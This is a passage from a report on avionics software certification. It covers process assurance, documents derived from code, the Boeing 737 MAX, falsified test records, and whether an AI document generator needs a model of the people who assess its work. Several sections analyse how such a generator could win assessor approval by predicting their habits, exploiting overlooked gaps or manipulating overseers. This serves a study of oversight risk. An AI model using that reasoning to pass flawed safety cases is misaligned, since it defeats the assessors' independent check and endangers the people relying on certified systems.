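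German judged that about 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications. The committee, relying on German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001), wrote that the anomalies included many serious, safety-related defects. Both descriptions can be right. German put the safety-critical software on a military aircraft at roughly 500,000 lines. At the average rate for Ada of 25 anomalies per thousand lines, that software would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them with safety implications.

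Computer security has a clearer example of documents failing to predict quality. Under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, a software company typically hires a contractor to write the required documents, which evaluators then read. The evaluation of Microsoft's Windows 2000 took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it. Microsoft credited better methods of preventing coding errors. Approvers of aircraft software follow a project from its early stages, so the gap between documents and quality may be smaller there.

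Rushby tried to estimate how much assurance Level A really provides. He called software perfect if it would never suffer a safety failure, however long it ran. Since only imperfect software can fail,

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

If DO-178B alone accounted for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, it would have to reduce the chance of imperfection to about one in a billion. Rushby thought recent software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often, and that the massive testing of complete aircraft could keep the second factor, the chance that imperfect software fails, below one in a thousand. With those figures, the standard would only have to reduce the chance of imperfection to about one in 10,000. The inputs are rough guesses, but testing may well deserve some of the credit that people give to process.

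Company culture may also deserve some credit. The 2007 committee suggested that avionics engineers are meticulous because they know that lives depend on their code. Certification can encourage this attitude. The National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) says participants largely agreed that a good process did not guarantee good software. But one panelist argued that DO-178B made engineers reflect on their work and find flaws that the standard did not address.

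Workshop participants also warned that automation could weaken this effect, because people who no longer take part in testing are less likely to notice a gross omission. A company that generated its review records automatically might therefore produce the same evidence as before but lose some of the benefit of having people do the work.

### Documents written after the code

Engineers on some projects write code first and derive the design and requirements from it, although certification documents usually suggest that they write requirements, then a design, then code. For the FAA study *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016) sent a survey to more than 3,500 people in the industry. Of the 162 who answered the questions on software, 40 percent had worked on at least one project that derived documents such as requirements from more detailed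 material, usually the code. Authorities had approved nearly all of these projects.

Reverse engineering may be less common than the survey suggests, because fewer than 5 percent of the people contacted replied, and those with experience of it had more reason to reply. The researchers also examined 13 projects at Verocel, a company that produces certification evidence by reverse engineering and employed two of the researchers. All 13 projects had gained approval.

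DO-178B allows reverse engineering to fill gaps in a project's data, and applicants have to describe their development process in their plans, so the practice is not falsification. The danger is that documents derived from the code will repeat its mistakes. Suppose engineer A's function switches pedal sensors after 30 milliseconds instead of the 20 that safe braking requires. A generator that derived the requirement from the code would write 30 milliseconds, and the code would then pass its test with perfect traceability.

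Romanski and colleagues therefore want the derived requirements judged by experts who know how the system should behave. About 60 percent of the developers in their survey had access to such experts. For the brakes, the expert would need to know about stopping a car but not A's motives.

Surveys also support applicants' reports that approvers differ. In an older survey cited by the National Research Council's committee, 76 percent of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. In Romanski and colleagues' survey, 18 percent of approvers said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering, but developers reported that authorities had initially rejected fewer than 5 percent of such projects.

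### Requirements lost between companies

According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements, not programming errors. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), who worked for Boeing, investigated the causes for the FAA in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*. They analyzed eight real scenarios, sent questionnaires to two groups of experts, and received ten responses from each group. In one scenario, nobody had specified how a system should reset its stored values when it powered up in flight.

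One of their main recommendations was to make clear which company does what. An aircraft manufacturer may assume that its requirements are ready for programmers when the supplier still has to break them down further. If neither company plans to check that step, both can follow their plans and still miss an error. Seventeen of the 20 experts worked for Boeing, so the study covers the manufacturer's view better than the suppliers'.

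Reviews of actual supply chains have found similar gaps. According to AIN (2014), a review of the Boeing 787 found cases in which complete and accurate design requirements had not passed from Boeing through its main supplier to the subcontractors. *Supply Chain's Weak Links* (AeroSafety World, 2008) summarizes an earlier government audit of 21 major suppliers of aircraft components. Twenty did not fully meet requirements, and about two-thirds had deficient product records or documentation.

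Records can be deficient without being false. An organizational record could reveal many of these deficiencies, for example by showing that a supplier never acknowledged a requirement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS had behaved as Boeing designed it to, so checking the code against its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

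Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract an unwanted activation, so it rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Boeing employees called authorized representatives had a formal duty to check compliance on the FAA's behalf.

In September 2020, investigators for the US House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, software that moves the tail surface that controls the nose. The pilot had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move that surface, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not find out.

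Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

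The FAA had not learned of these problems from the certification file. They became public after the crashes, when investigators obtained internal messages, test results and the survey, and interviewed people involved. Even an organizational record confirming that every authorized representative held the right appointment would not have shown whether they felt free to object.

The month before the FAA certified the first MAX, unions representing its staff opposed plans to reduce the agency's direct involvement in certification from about 40 percent of its certification resources to 15 percent (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report*, 2017). The unions' members had an interest in keeping that work, and their objection does not prove that more FAA staff would have caught the problem with MCAS.

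There are also good reasons to use company employees as approvers. Rushby noted that they can know a system more intimately than outsiders, and that using them makes more people available for oversight. He worried about outsourced projects whose approvers were external consultants without this knowledge. But employees also depend on the company for their careers, so they may find it harder than outsiders to report the problems they notice.

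After the crashes, a panel of independent experts found "a disconnect between Boeing’s senior management and engineering employees" over safety oversight, according to Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*.

### Falsified tests of submarine steel

The papers for the MAX relied on a bad assumption and omitted important information. At Bradken, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, test records were false. Bradken made steel castings for the hulls of US Navy submarines, and the Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness. According to the US Justice Department, the foundry's director of metallurgy falsified results for at least 240 batches between 1985 and 2017 to hide failed tests. She pleaded guilty in 2021.

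The fraud came to light when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but misleadingly suggested that fraud was not the cause. It paid $10.9 million in a 2020 settlement. Prosecutors did not allege that any submarine hull had failed.

The director's role would not have looked suspicious in an organizational record, since a director of metallurgy is a natural choice to certify steel. Knowing her financial incentives might not have helped either. Her lawyer said greed played no part, and she told investigators that she had changed some results because she thought requiring tests at −100°F was stupid. An assessor would have needed to know her opinion of the test, or to compare the reported results with the original cards.

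Some false records describe work that nobody did. In 2024 Boeing told the FAA that workers on the 787 in South Carolina had recorded a required test as complete without performing it. A colleague had noticed and told a manager. Later that year, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

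Both the steel and the 787 tests concerned hardware, but engineer B's review record is the same kind of entry.

### Who needs to know about workload and incentives

A generator given only the official roles, organization chart and reported results could have written compliant-looking documents for Boeing or Bradken. At Bradken, it would have copied false results into well-organized certificates, because nothing in its inputs would have revealed the fraud.

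Knowledge of workload, incentives and informal authority is more useful to the assessor, who has to decide whether to believe the records. The assessor can request much of this information. A contract that penalizes extra training would justify a closer look, as would a log showing that a reviewer approved 4,000 lines of code in ten minutes. Interpreting such facts takes some understanding of people, but it is often enough to know that they cut corners when they are short of time.

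An assessor can also check records against original data without predicting who is likely to falsify them. If a fraction f of the records is false and the assessor picks n at random from a large file, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 percent are false, a sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, but the assessor still has to recognize it. For a past code review, that may mean questioning B and judging whether the answers are believable. A behavioural model of people, whether in a human assessor's head or in software, would help most here.

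As with reviewers' competence, the generator would need to know more about people only if the company asked it to make the judgement, for example by writing in a safety case that the reviews were effective.

### What investigations of failures leave out

Investigators examine crashes and frauds, but seldom projects in which people under similar pressure did their work properly. The share of Boeing's representatives who perceived undue pressure, 39 percent, may have been unusually high, but nobody can tell without comparable surveys at manufacturers whose aircraft did not crash. Investigators also know how events ended, which makes it easier to pick out the one test result or message that should have worried people.

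The known cases also leave out failures that nobody has discovered. The false steel results went undetected for about three decades, and other companies may have undetected false records. The known cases therefore prove that compliant documents can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong.

DeSalvo and Fogarty recognized a similar problem with their eight scenarios. They warned that tracing major accidents to their causes would not identify every problem with requirements. They turned to experienced engineers for a broader view, but engineers can report only the problems they noticed.

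A better study would choose completed projects at random, regardless of their safety record. Researchers would compare a sample of review and test records with login times and machine logs, and privately interview the people named in the records. They could then estimate how often the records were false, and whether workload or pressure made false records more likely.

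## Theoretical arguments on whether a generator must model people

Certification documents mostly record roles, reporting lines and events, which a company can store without predicting anyone's behavior. A generator might still need a model of how people behave to write those documents well. Some AI safety researchers would prefer to avoid such models because they think knowledge of people makes an AI system more dangerous. But two mathematical results seem to imply that any capable system must contain a model of its surroundings, which for a generator include the assessor.

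### The case for keeping models of people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to be wary of AI systems that model people. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work), but its main example is an engineering job.

Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting metrics and arguments. If the system knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have designed the network partly to win the developers' approval. The developers would have trouble noticing, because they would be checking the design with the same judgement the system had learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant call this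 a loss of independent audits. They compare it to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Some invented numbers show how much an assessor could lose. Say half of a generator's safety cases are sound, and the assessor accepts 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the flawed ones. The chance that an accepted case is sound is then

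0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82 percent.

If the generator could predict the assessor well enough to get 60 percent of its flawed cases accepted, the chance would fall to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60 percent.

That is not much better than the 50 percent the assessor started with. Acceptance is now weaker evidence about the safety case, even though the assessor is no less careful.

Kumar and Garrabrant want to separate the knowledge that goes into a design from the judgement people use to check it, much as DO-178C separates the programmer from the tester.

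Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. If developers accidentally reverse the sign of an objective, a system meant to solve puzzles will merely fail at them, while a system with a detailed representation of human preferences might pursue what people most want to avoid. A good psychological model would also help a system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss, and Kumar and Garrabrant think it is only a small step from having such a model to using it to manipulate people. Two further concerns, that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer or might pursue goals of its own, seem remote for a system that writes safety plans.

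Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard their arguments as decisive. The main difficulty is specifying a useful job in a way that does not depend on knowing people. Engineers have already done much of this work for the brakes. SR-12, which requires switching pedal sensors within 20 milliseconds, refers to a signal, a range and a time limit. Kumar and Garrabrant list systems with clear formal specifications among the approaches that need no human model.

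They recommend deciding early whether to model people, since a developer who does so at all should do it very well. They also think an AI trained in a simulated world is much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text. A company that builds its generator from an ordinary language model has therefore already made the riskier choice.

### What a system loses without them

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputed little of this reasoning but disagreed with the conclusion. Shah expects AI systems to contain models of people and would rather work out how to handle that.

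One objection is that leaving out information about what people want makes a system less useful. A system could do an enormous number of things, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so 20 bits would narrow a million options to about one. The most useful systems will obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and Shah argues that a system with that much information about people's wishes understands people well. Developers who leave this information out would therefore need either a large technical lead over their competitors or strong international coordination.

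Shah allowed that tools working from formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited. In the brake example, a generator can implement SR-12 without the reasons for the 20-millisecond figure, because engineers have supplied the information it needs. But it cannot detect what they left out, such as how the pedal feels after the switch.

Shah's other objection is that developers who insist on keeping an AI system ignorant of people may have to give up examining how it reasons. Such scrutiny might make the system much safer, but a system under scrutiny is likely to learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. Kumar and Garrabrant had acknowledged a milder version of this problem. Whenever developers reject a strange design and adjust the system, they push the process a little towards designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this pressure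 to be weaker than the pressure from a system that consults its own model of people as it works.

In a later conversation with Shah, Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks that both deserve some effort, and that far fewer researchers work on avoiding human models. Shah still thought avoiding them was unlikely to succeed, but agreed that it makes sense to steer AI towards fields such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Neither was discussing certification, but their positions seem closer when applied to braking software than to AI in general. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a generator learns from the people who judge its work.

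### Complying with a standard and satisfying an assessor

A generator could use three kinds of input: technical facts *T*, such as the code and test results; the organizational record *O*; and information about the reader *R*, here the assessor. Its output is then a document

*d* = *g*(*T*, *O*, *R*).

A document complies if it meets the standard's requirements, and it is accepted if the assessor approves it. Let *C*(*T*, *O*) be the set of documents that comply. If *R* has no effect on this set, the same documents comply whoever the assessor is. A generator can then choose one using *T* and *O* alone, so compliance does not require it to model the reader.

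This argument depends on how definite the requirements are. It works well for DO-178C's objectives and for the independence rules in all three standards, which a program can check against a small table of people and departments. It also holds for IEC 61508's requirement for understandable documents, since *O* can contain the users' roles. It is weaker for alternative methods and for the Overarching Properties, where an evaluator has to find a new argument convincing, because compliance is then hard to define without mentioning the evaluator.

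The argument also shows only that a suitable document exists. A developer might still find it easier to train a generator on documents that assessors accepted than to program every requirement, and the generator could then learn the assessors' habits along with the rules.

A simple example shows how much knowing those habits could help. Suppose 60 percent of assessors emphasize testing and 40 percent emphasize traceability. A document suited to its assessor passes with probability 0.9, and any other passes with probability 0.5.

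| Document | Assessor stresses tests | Assessor stresses traceability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasizes tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Emphasizes traceability | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Suited to the actual assessor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Satisfies both kinds of assessor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

If the assessor is unknown, the generator's best strategy is to emphasize tests every time, which passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74 percent of the time. Knowing the assessor raises the pass rate by 16 percentage points, to 90 percent.

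Predicting the kind of assessor raises the pass rate only if the prediction is right more often than always guessing "tests", which is right 60 percent of the time. If the generator identifies either kind of assessor correctly with probability *q*, its document passes with probability 0.5 + 0.4*q*, which exceeds 74 percent only when *q* is above 0.6. With *q* at 0.8, the document passes 82 percent of the time.

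The last row of the table matters most for confinement. If one document can satisfy both kinds of assessor, knowing which one will read it adds nothing. But such a document might be longer and more tiresome to read. If that lowered its chance of passing to 85 percent with either assessor, knowing the assessor would still add 5 percentage points. A company could also get the full 90 percent by asking the assessor what to emphasize and passing on the answer.

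Shah's point about oversight shows up as soon as the assessor replies. Suppose the generator submits a document that emphasizes tests, and the assessor rejects it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this assessor stresses traceability rises from 40 percent to

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 77 percent.

A single rejection changes the generator's best choice for its next attempt, even if the generator has no material on psychology. To hide the individual verdicts, a company could have an engineer translate each rejection into a correction tied to a particular clause, and give the generator only the correction. A long series of corrections would still reveal something about the person behind them.

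In all of these cases, a compliant document was available. Suppose instead that nobody reviewed version 1.4 of the braking code. No truthful document can then show the required review, so *C*(*T*, *O*) is empty. A generator built to comply can only report that the review is missing, but one built to gain acceptance can still improve its chances by predicting which gaps this assessor tends to overlook. Covering both tests and traceability can't make up for the missing review, so a model of the reader remains useful to the second generator even though the document should fail.

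Developers therefore have a reason to score a generator on whether its documents meet the requirements, checked against the original evidence, rather than on how often assessors approve them.

### What the good regulator theorem establishes

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) studies regulators, which respond to events in a system to control the outcome. In one example, an airport control tower responds to aircraft positions and fuel levels while snow and mechanical emergencies disturb the traffic. If the title were literally true of every system that deals with people, a generator dealing with an assessor would have to be a model of the assessor.

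In the theorem, an event *s* in the system and a response *r* from the regulator together determine an outcome *z*. Regulation is best when the entropy of the outcomes,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes spread, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each event, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some mapping *h*.

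For the proof, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to an event in a way that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes responds to the same event in a way that leads to *z*₂. It could make the outcomes less spread out by favoring whichever of the two is already more common overall, so it is not among the best regulators. All of a best regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Removing all but one of those responses makes the regulator no worse and leaves a mapping from events to responses.

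Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model, which is a very loose use of the word. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could copy its input to its output and still qualify. The mapping may even be constant, so a generator that sends every assessor the same document, covering both tests and traceability, would count as a "model" of the assessors although it contains no information about any of them.

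Low entropy is also a strange goal for a generator. If it always submitted a blank page and every assessor rejected the page, the outcome would never vary, so the generator would count as a perfect regulator.

Conant and Ashby's assumptions also do not fit the acceptance example. They assume that the response and the event fully determine the outcome, but in the example even a well-suited document fails one time in ten. Their proof also gives the regulator perfect information about the system, as Wentworth points out, but a generator cannot see what its assessor cares about. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered those unnecessarily complex.

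Wentworth proved a more useful version, in which a regulator does have to store a model in the ordinary sense. It has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected value.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to keep some of it for later.
- The regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can pose many different problems, so that any difference in what the earlier information implied about the system could change the best decision.

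Under these conditions, whatever the regulator stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the regulator's earlier observations.

Suppose a generator reads an assessor's comments at the planning review, keeps notes, and months later answers questions about the test results. If its developers score it on acceptance, the relevant system includes the assessor, and a perfect generator with minimal notes might have to store the probability that this assessor stresses traceability. If they score it on compliance, the relevant system consists of the technical facts and the organizational record, and the best notes would omit the assessor's preferences. The theorem can therefore support a requirement to model people only if the task has already been defined to include them. Real generators are also imperfect and have ample storage. A company can keep all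 the correspondence, which contains the same information, without turning it into a prediction.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) used a different approach to find a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable range indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

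Because of this generality, the beliefs can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which an observer may credit with an unchanging belief about the door. Similarly, if every assessor accepts a safety plan template, an observer could describe the template as "believing" that assessors will accept it, but nobody could use that belief to deceive an assessor.

### What the world-model theorem establishes

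In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this ambiguity by defining a world model as an estimate of the probability that the environment moves from one state to another when an agent takes a particular action. They prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent chooses its actions can work out such an estimate.

The agent has to handle many goals, each made up of a sequence of sub-goals. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to *n* sub-goals. If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

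|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

In the proof, an experimenter gives an agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent can submit documents to a large pool of assessors who accept 74 percent of them. The experimenter asks it to get either at most *r* acceptances in 50 submissions or more than *r*. A competent agent pursues the likelier result, so it aims for more than *r* when *r* is small and at most *r* when *r* is large. An ideal agent switches when *r* is about 37, which is 74 percent of 50. The experimenter can therefore learn the acceptance rate from the agent's choices, so the agent's behavior must contain that information.

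For an agent that handles goals with up to 101 sub-goals and has a δ of 0.1, the bound puts the estimate within about 6.5 percentage points of the true 74 percent. With at most 11 sub-goals, the error could reach 21 points. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error stayed low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

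This result about knowledge does not cover every generator. If it did, it would be a problem for confinement. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. In the acceptance example, a generator that submits one document needs to know that emphasizing tests works more often, but not that the rates are 74 and 66 percent.

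The table compares the theorem's conditions with two possible jobs for an AI system.

| Condition | Writing documents from a project's files | Running the whole certification, including dealings with the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Goals involve long sequences of steps | Often not | Yes |
| The agent is competent at a wide variety of goals | Only at those the standard calls for | Perhaps, if it is a general-purpose agent |
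| Every state can be reached from every other | No, because a completed review stays on record | No, for the same reason |
| Probabilities stay the same over time | Largely, for code and tests | Doubtful, because assessors remember earlier submissions |
| The agent sees the complete state | Nearly, for files and records | No, because the assessor's opinions are hidden |

Neither job meets all the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent doing either one will learn the model. The agent could still learn it, and an agent that runs the whole certification comes close enough to meeting the conditions that this possibility should be taken seriously. To plan over many months, such an agent would benefit from estimates of how an assessor will react to a late change or an open problem report.

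Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the original result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent cannot fully see. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, each offering just two alternatives, are enough to recover the probabilities from agents that do not act at random.

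The extension requires goals that refer to the true state of the world, including parts that the agent cannot observe. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to the agent's observations, even a perfect agent need not know the underlying state of the world. An assessor's verdict is an observation, so an agent that works towards favorable verdicts might learn how often a particular assessor accepts late changes without representing what the assessor believes about them. Predicting verdicts still counts as a behavioral model of people, but a much less detailed one than a psychological profile.

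The theorem also leaves developers some control over what an agent has to know. Richens and colleagues recover the probability of each change of state from goals about that change, so if an agent's goals concern only code, tests and versions, their method would recover a model of only those things. The goal "get the brakes certified" involves the assessor, whereas "list every requirement without a passing test" does not. A system may also know things that its job does not require, as a language model trained on human text does, and only experiments can show how much of that knowledge affects the documents it writes.

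### What software reveals about the people who made it

Kumar and Garrabrant noticed that even a task that seems unrelated to people can reveal something about whoever set it. A puzzle, for example, contains clues about its designer, and software may contain clues about a whole company.

Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, an idea now known as Conway's law. Consider a diagram of a system in which lines connect the subsystems that interact. The groups that designed two interacting subsystems must have communicated to agree on an interface, while groups whose subsystems do not interact had nothing to negotiate. The diagram of the system therefore resembles a diagram of which groups communicated.

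In one of Conway's examples, a research organization assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

If this holds for the brakes, a generator could learn about the company from the code alone. Even with every name removed from the files, a narrow, carefully specified interface between the pedal sensor software and the pressure control software might suggest that two separate teams, or even two companies, wrote them.

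Even if Conway was right, the exact structure of an organization cannot be inferred from the system's structure alone. One group may design several subsystems, which makes the organization's diagram a collapsed version of the system's. The design work for four subsystems, for example, can be divided among groups in 15 ways, from one group for everything to a separate group for each. Conway also conceded in a note that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation.

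Later researchers treated the law as something to test. According to *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024), it became more generally known as the mirroring hypothesis. One version predicts that organizations whose parts work fairly independently will produce more modular products, meaning that engineers can change the products' parts separately. *The mirroring hypothesis*, by Colfer and Baldwin, also applies the idea to groups of firms, which makes it relevant to a car maker and its brake supplier.

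MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, attribute mirroring to how organizations look for solutions. Existing lines of authority, routines and habits of communication limit which designs people consider. The website Softpanorama summarizes the results as strong evidence for the mirroring hypothesis and says that distributed teams tend to develop more modular products.

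Studies of other industries suggest that the match between product and organizational structures depends on circumstances. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* examined 100 components and supply relationships at three air conditioning firms. When a component's design was stable, the firms shared less information with suppliers of loosely connected parts, as the hypothesis predicts. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) found that the match gets worse when engineers do innovative work, because they misjudge where one module ends and another begins and therefore focus on the wrong technical connections. A generator could therefore probably infer more about the company from a mature braking system than from a new design.

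*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021), a large study of 25 open-source projects, examined whether developers who worked on the same or related files also communicated with each other. The degree of match was unrelated to the number of bugs or the amount of code that developers rewrote. This casts doubt on the idea that such mirroring improves software, at least by those two measures. It does not show that mirroring is absent, so it does little to ease concerns about what code reveals about its developers.

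Mauerer and colleagues' method is more worrying for confinement than Conway's law. They reconstructed who worked with whom from version histories, mailing lists and issue trackers. A company's configuration management system holds similar material, and a generator that works on traceability may need access to some of it. Replacing names with labels would hide identities but leave the pattern of who changes which file and who answers whom.

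A generator could infer mostly organizational facts this way, such as which people form a team and which teams talk to each other. The organizational record that the standards require already contains much of this information. Timestamps and written comments are more sensitive because they could show, for example, that one reviewer approves everything late on Fridays. An independence check uses neither, so the company can withhold both from the generator and leave them for the auditors to review.

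## Experiments on language models that write and review compliance documents

In published experiments, language models write and review engineering documents with almost no information about the people involved. Researchers usually give the model the technical material and a job title to adopt, such as "expert in software traceability". Nobody appears to have tested what changes when the model also receives a record of the organization's staff, roles and reporting lines.

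A program can do part of this work without a language model. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (2025) describes two tools that produce DO-178C documents by copying data from a project's repository into templates at the end of each release or short development cycle. This works because DO-178C prescribes much of the content and the project already records its artifacts and personnel. These are probably the closest existing tools to a confined generator, but filling in a template cannot produce a new argument, such as a justification for leaving a known fault unfixed.

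### Requirements written under a job title

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude on documents for the Bull Dog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle. Experts at a US defense university had written the documents to teach systems engineering. The researchers divided them into 52 passages of a paragraph or two and prompted each model to write its own version of each one.

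The prompts described the vehicle and its missions, and gave the model the role of a systems engineer with over 30 years of experience on defense programs. Some also named an intended beneficiary, such as the military commander who would use the vehicle. The example prompts include nothing about who would develop, check or approve the vehicle.

The researchers measured how closely the models' writing resembled the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1. All three models scored almost 0 with general prompts, and adding more detail about the content barely helped. When the researchers also limited the length of each answer, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. Because the measure is so sensitive to length, a high score is weak evidence that the engineering is right.

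The researchers then read the highest-scoring set, which came from Claude, and found serious errors. Claude put the cost of one vehicle at $383 million, compared with the experts' $0.6 million. It put the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, less than a tenth of its price for a single vehicle. In more than half of 35 passages, it also wrote detailed requirements in a document that was only supposed to describe needs.

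Topcu and colleagues suspect that Claude failed to recognize what the document was for at that stage of development. That purpose depends on how projects divide their work, which a company could explain in a sentence or two. Getting the prices right required engineering data and arithmetic. Neither error seems to have come from misunderstanding what anyone believed or wanted. Developers have since replaced all three models, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

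### Trace links and the effect of a role

*TraceLLM*, by Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), comes closest to a controlled test of information about people. They varied only the role in the prompt. The data came from a NASA scientific instrument with 22 requirements and 53 design elements, which make 1,166 possible pairs. Only 45 of these are true links. For each pair, GPT-4o Mini had to answer yes or no to whether the design element directly fulfilled the requirement.

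Precision is the share of the model's links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that it finds. The researchers combined the two in a score that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

| Role in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Expert in software traceability | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
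| Verification and validation analyst | About 0.50 | 0.56 | About 0.54 |
| Requirements analyst and software architect | About 0.50 | 0.56 | About 0.54 |
| Traceability expert, told that the artifacts come from an aerospace system | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Calling the model a traceability expert in the prompt raised recall from 0.56 to 0.69, a gain of roughly one link. The researchers set aside only a fifth of the data for comparing prompts, which would contain about nine true links, so the model found five without the title and about six with it. On separate test data, the best prompt scored only 0.57.

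The third row is the most relevant to confinement, because verification and validation analysts had decided which links in this data set were true. If the model did better by predicting how these analysts judge links, naming their occupation should have helped, but it made no difference. The title that did help contains the word "traceability", so it may have helped only by making the task clearer.

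Assigning the model a role also made little difference in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026). Five small open models turned 90 app reviews into software specifications, which one of the researchers scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness and clarity. Averaged over the five models, the specifications scored 3.08 with plain prompts and 3.16 with prompts that assigned a role.

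The same researchers gave two larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, much more material about people. The models had to link goals of the Rust programming language project to developers' chat messages, with 80,642 messages across nine cases. Developers used the messages to explain design decisions and coordinate their work as well as to discuss code. For each goal, and for the issue that tracked its implementation, each model chose the five most relevant pieces of discussion and explained each choice.

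When told to reason step by step, both models chose valid links for goals 73 percent of the time. For the more concrete issues, GPT-5.5 reached 91 percent and DeepSeek-R1 62 percent. Without that instruction, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on issues, at 67 percent. The researchers scored the explanations between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5 on average. They ran each combination of model, prompt and case only once. They also had no complete list of true links, so they could not tell how many the models missed.

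A link counted as valid if both items concerned the same objective, task, technical concern, dependency or design discussion. An assessor can apply that test without knowing who wrote a message or why. The models may still have used clues about who wrote a message and why, since chat messages resemble the material from which Mauerer and colleagues reconstructed who worked with whom. Dąbrowski and colleagues would have needed to repeat the task without names and social conversation to find out.

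### Models as reviewers of assurance cases

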